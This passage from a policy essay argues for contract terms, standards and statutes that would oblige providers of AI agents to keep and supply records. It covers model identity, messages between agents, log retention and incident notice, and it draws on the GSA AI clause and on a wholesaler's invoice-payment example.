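A contract is the quickest route, but standard terms favour the provider. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 public policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools and found that they consistently make the customer responsible for checking the output. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer has paid. Business terms may be more generous, but a wholesaler shouldn't assume so.

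Even the US government had to compromise on its proposed contract terms. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that, after industry comments, the June draft narrowed the government's licence from any lawful purpose to the work defined in the contract. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties. But it kept the 72-hour incident notice and 30 days' notice of planned material changes. A private negotiator can expect providers to object more to documenting how their systems work than to giving notice of incidents and changes.

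The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued it as a deviation from its ordinary rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) suggests that private buyers copy the clause's combination of change notices, access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs itself, without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. This is a good suggestion, because a notice is of little use to a buyer that can't try the new model before the old one is withdrawn.

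With an industry standard, operators would not each have to write their own list of fields, and auditors could use the same tools for every provider. But the relevant standards are still drafts or leave important fields optional, and providers can decline to follow them.

Only a statute can help people who have no contract, such as the supplier waiting to be paid. Legislators work slowly, though, and can leave gaps. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) identifies a gap of about 16 months in the EU, caused by the postponement, during which a person refused credit can demand an explanation but the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to have kept the logs that would support it. Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to document technology that materially influences consequential decisions, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), but paying an invoice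 is unlikely to count as one.

Operators can put the whole set into contracts now, and standards bodies can settle the field names. Legislators would do best to impose only a short, slow-changing duty to keep the core records and produce them when an agent harms someone outside the contract.

### Who should owe the records

Many operators buy an agent from a software company that rents the model from a separate provider. Economists who study accidents would place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to agents and adds that if several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in reducing it. It finds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for agents.

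*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that the company selling an agent be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority, misleading claims of compliance and failure to keep required logs. That is a sensible starting point, since the seller chose the harness and the default permissions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the model's developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular set of tools. But the seller can't log which model responded unless the developer discloses it.

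The seller should therefore owe the operator the whole set, and the developer should owe the seller the items only the developer can supply. Under GSA's June draft, duties would similarly pass down the supply chain to developers with no direct government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). A small seller may be unable to force such terms on a large developer, or may go out of business, so the operator should ask for a direct right to require the developer to preserve records after an incident.

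### Contract terms in outline

A lawyer would need to adapt these terms to local law. The periods match those suggested earlier.

1. The provider supplies the records it holds that help answer the six questions about any named run. The attached table is the least it must supply.
2. Every response names the model and version that answered. If no model on the operator's approved list is available, the run stops.
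3. The operator receives a readable, word-for-word copy of every message between agents.
4. The provider keeps its logs and the means to decrypt reasoning for as long as the operator keeps its own log. It sends the latest code from the log's hash chain every hour.
5. The provider gives notice of changes and lets the operator test each new model version alongside the old one for 30 days.
6. After an incident, the provider stops deleting records within one working day and gives the agreed reader the traces within five. If no reader has access within ten, the traces go to the operator in confidence.
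7. For anything it withholds, the provider states the type of information, the harm it fears and when the reason will end.
8. If either side can't produce a record it agreed to keep, the reader decides the point that record would have settled in the other side's favour, up to an agreed sum.
9. The provider doesn't withdraw a type of record that it supplied when the contract began, unless the operator agrees.
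10. The operator keeps the records confidential and doesn't use them to train a model.
11. Part of the annual fee falls due only when the operator has received the documents.

Providers will probably resist the eighth term most, because it makes them pay when a log is missing. Capping these payments each year at the fees paid would make the term easier to accept. An operator that can secure only a few terms should ask for the model's name, the messages between agents and the retention of records, because these cost the provider little.

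### Signs that an offer falls short

- The provider promises "comprehensive logging" but lists no fields.
- The log names the model requested, not the one that answered.
- The only proof of approval is a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. Zhao would accept this as evidence that someone clicked, but not that a person authorised those exact details.
- The provider calls its logs "tamper-proof" but can't name a matching record that somebody else writes.
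- The provider deletes logs after 30 days. The wholesaler's records from 3 November would have disappeared on the day its supplier complained.
- The provider gives notice only when it retires a model.
- The provider's promise to cover legal claims has exceptions that the customer can't check. Treude notes that OpenAI's terms exclude business customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features, so a customer needs a list of those features.

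Before signing, the operator can spend an afternoon on the most revealing check, which is to run one harmless invoice through the agent, ask for the complete record and try to answer the six questions from it.

### "Customers can bargain or use an open model"

A critic of any minimum set can argue that customers who value records will pay for them and providers will compete to supply them, while a fixed list would raise costs for everyone, including customers whose agents do nothing risky. Providers do seem to differ, since Anthropic's coding agent apparently leaves delegation readable while OpenAI encrypts it.

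Customers can also stop using hosted models altogether. The wholesaler could run everything on machines it controls, using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The wholesaler would then hold every delegation message and reasoning trace, and no provider could change the model overnight. Moore (2026), in *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare*, argues that an organisation can freeze and rerun such a system. He recommends using one where transparency matters most, alongside commercial models where their abilities justify depending on a provider.

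For matching invoices, this may well be the better choice. If a suitable server rents for €4 an hour and runs for two hours on each of 21 working days, it costs €168 a month. Finding someone to secure and update it is harder. Moore acknowledges that open weights don't explain why a model acted as it did, and the wholesaler would have no provider to share a loss with. Some buyers may also face restrictions on using open models. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to GSA's draft partly because it might exclude open-source AI.

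The objection is strong for a company with technical staff and a routine task, but weaker for one that buys a finished agent online, where there is nobody to bargain with and the buyer may not know what to ask for. It doesn't apply to the packaging supplier, which had no say in the wholesaler's choice of agent. A voluntary list resolves much of the cost complaint, because customers who don't need it can ignore it.

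### "Any minimum will become a ceiling"

Critics from the other side fear that a minimum would leave operators worse off. Once a list exists, a provider can supply only those items and refuse the rest as "beyond the standard". Auditors may check the list instead of asking whether anyone could reconstruct an incident. Providers that now offer more could cut back without embarrassment. A list written in 2026 would also not cover whatever agents start doing in 2028. Large suppliers would have more influence than small operators over any official version, and GSA's trade-secret exemption shows how a requirement can shrink during consultation.

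No study has measured this effect for agents, but the incentive is real, and the contract's wording can only reduce it. The first term helps by requiring the provider to answer the six questions, with the list as the minimum answer. The ninth term would have given Codex customers grounds to object when OpenAI encrypted their delegation messages. An expiry date, perhaps two years after signing, would force both sides to repeat the removal test on a new kind of incident.

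Providers also need a reason to exceed the minimum. Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of evidence, which would let a provider whose agent had passed independent tests advertise a higher level than a rival that had only filled in the forms.

Some providers will disclose no more than the minimum anyway. Even that would be a large improvement for an operator that now receives only a closing message and a usage count. A hospital or bank that already negotiates for more could lose some of what it gets, so its contract should state that the list doesn't reduce any right it has elsewhere.
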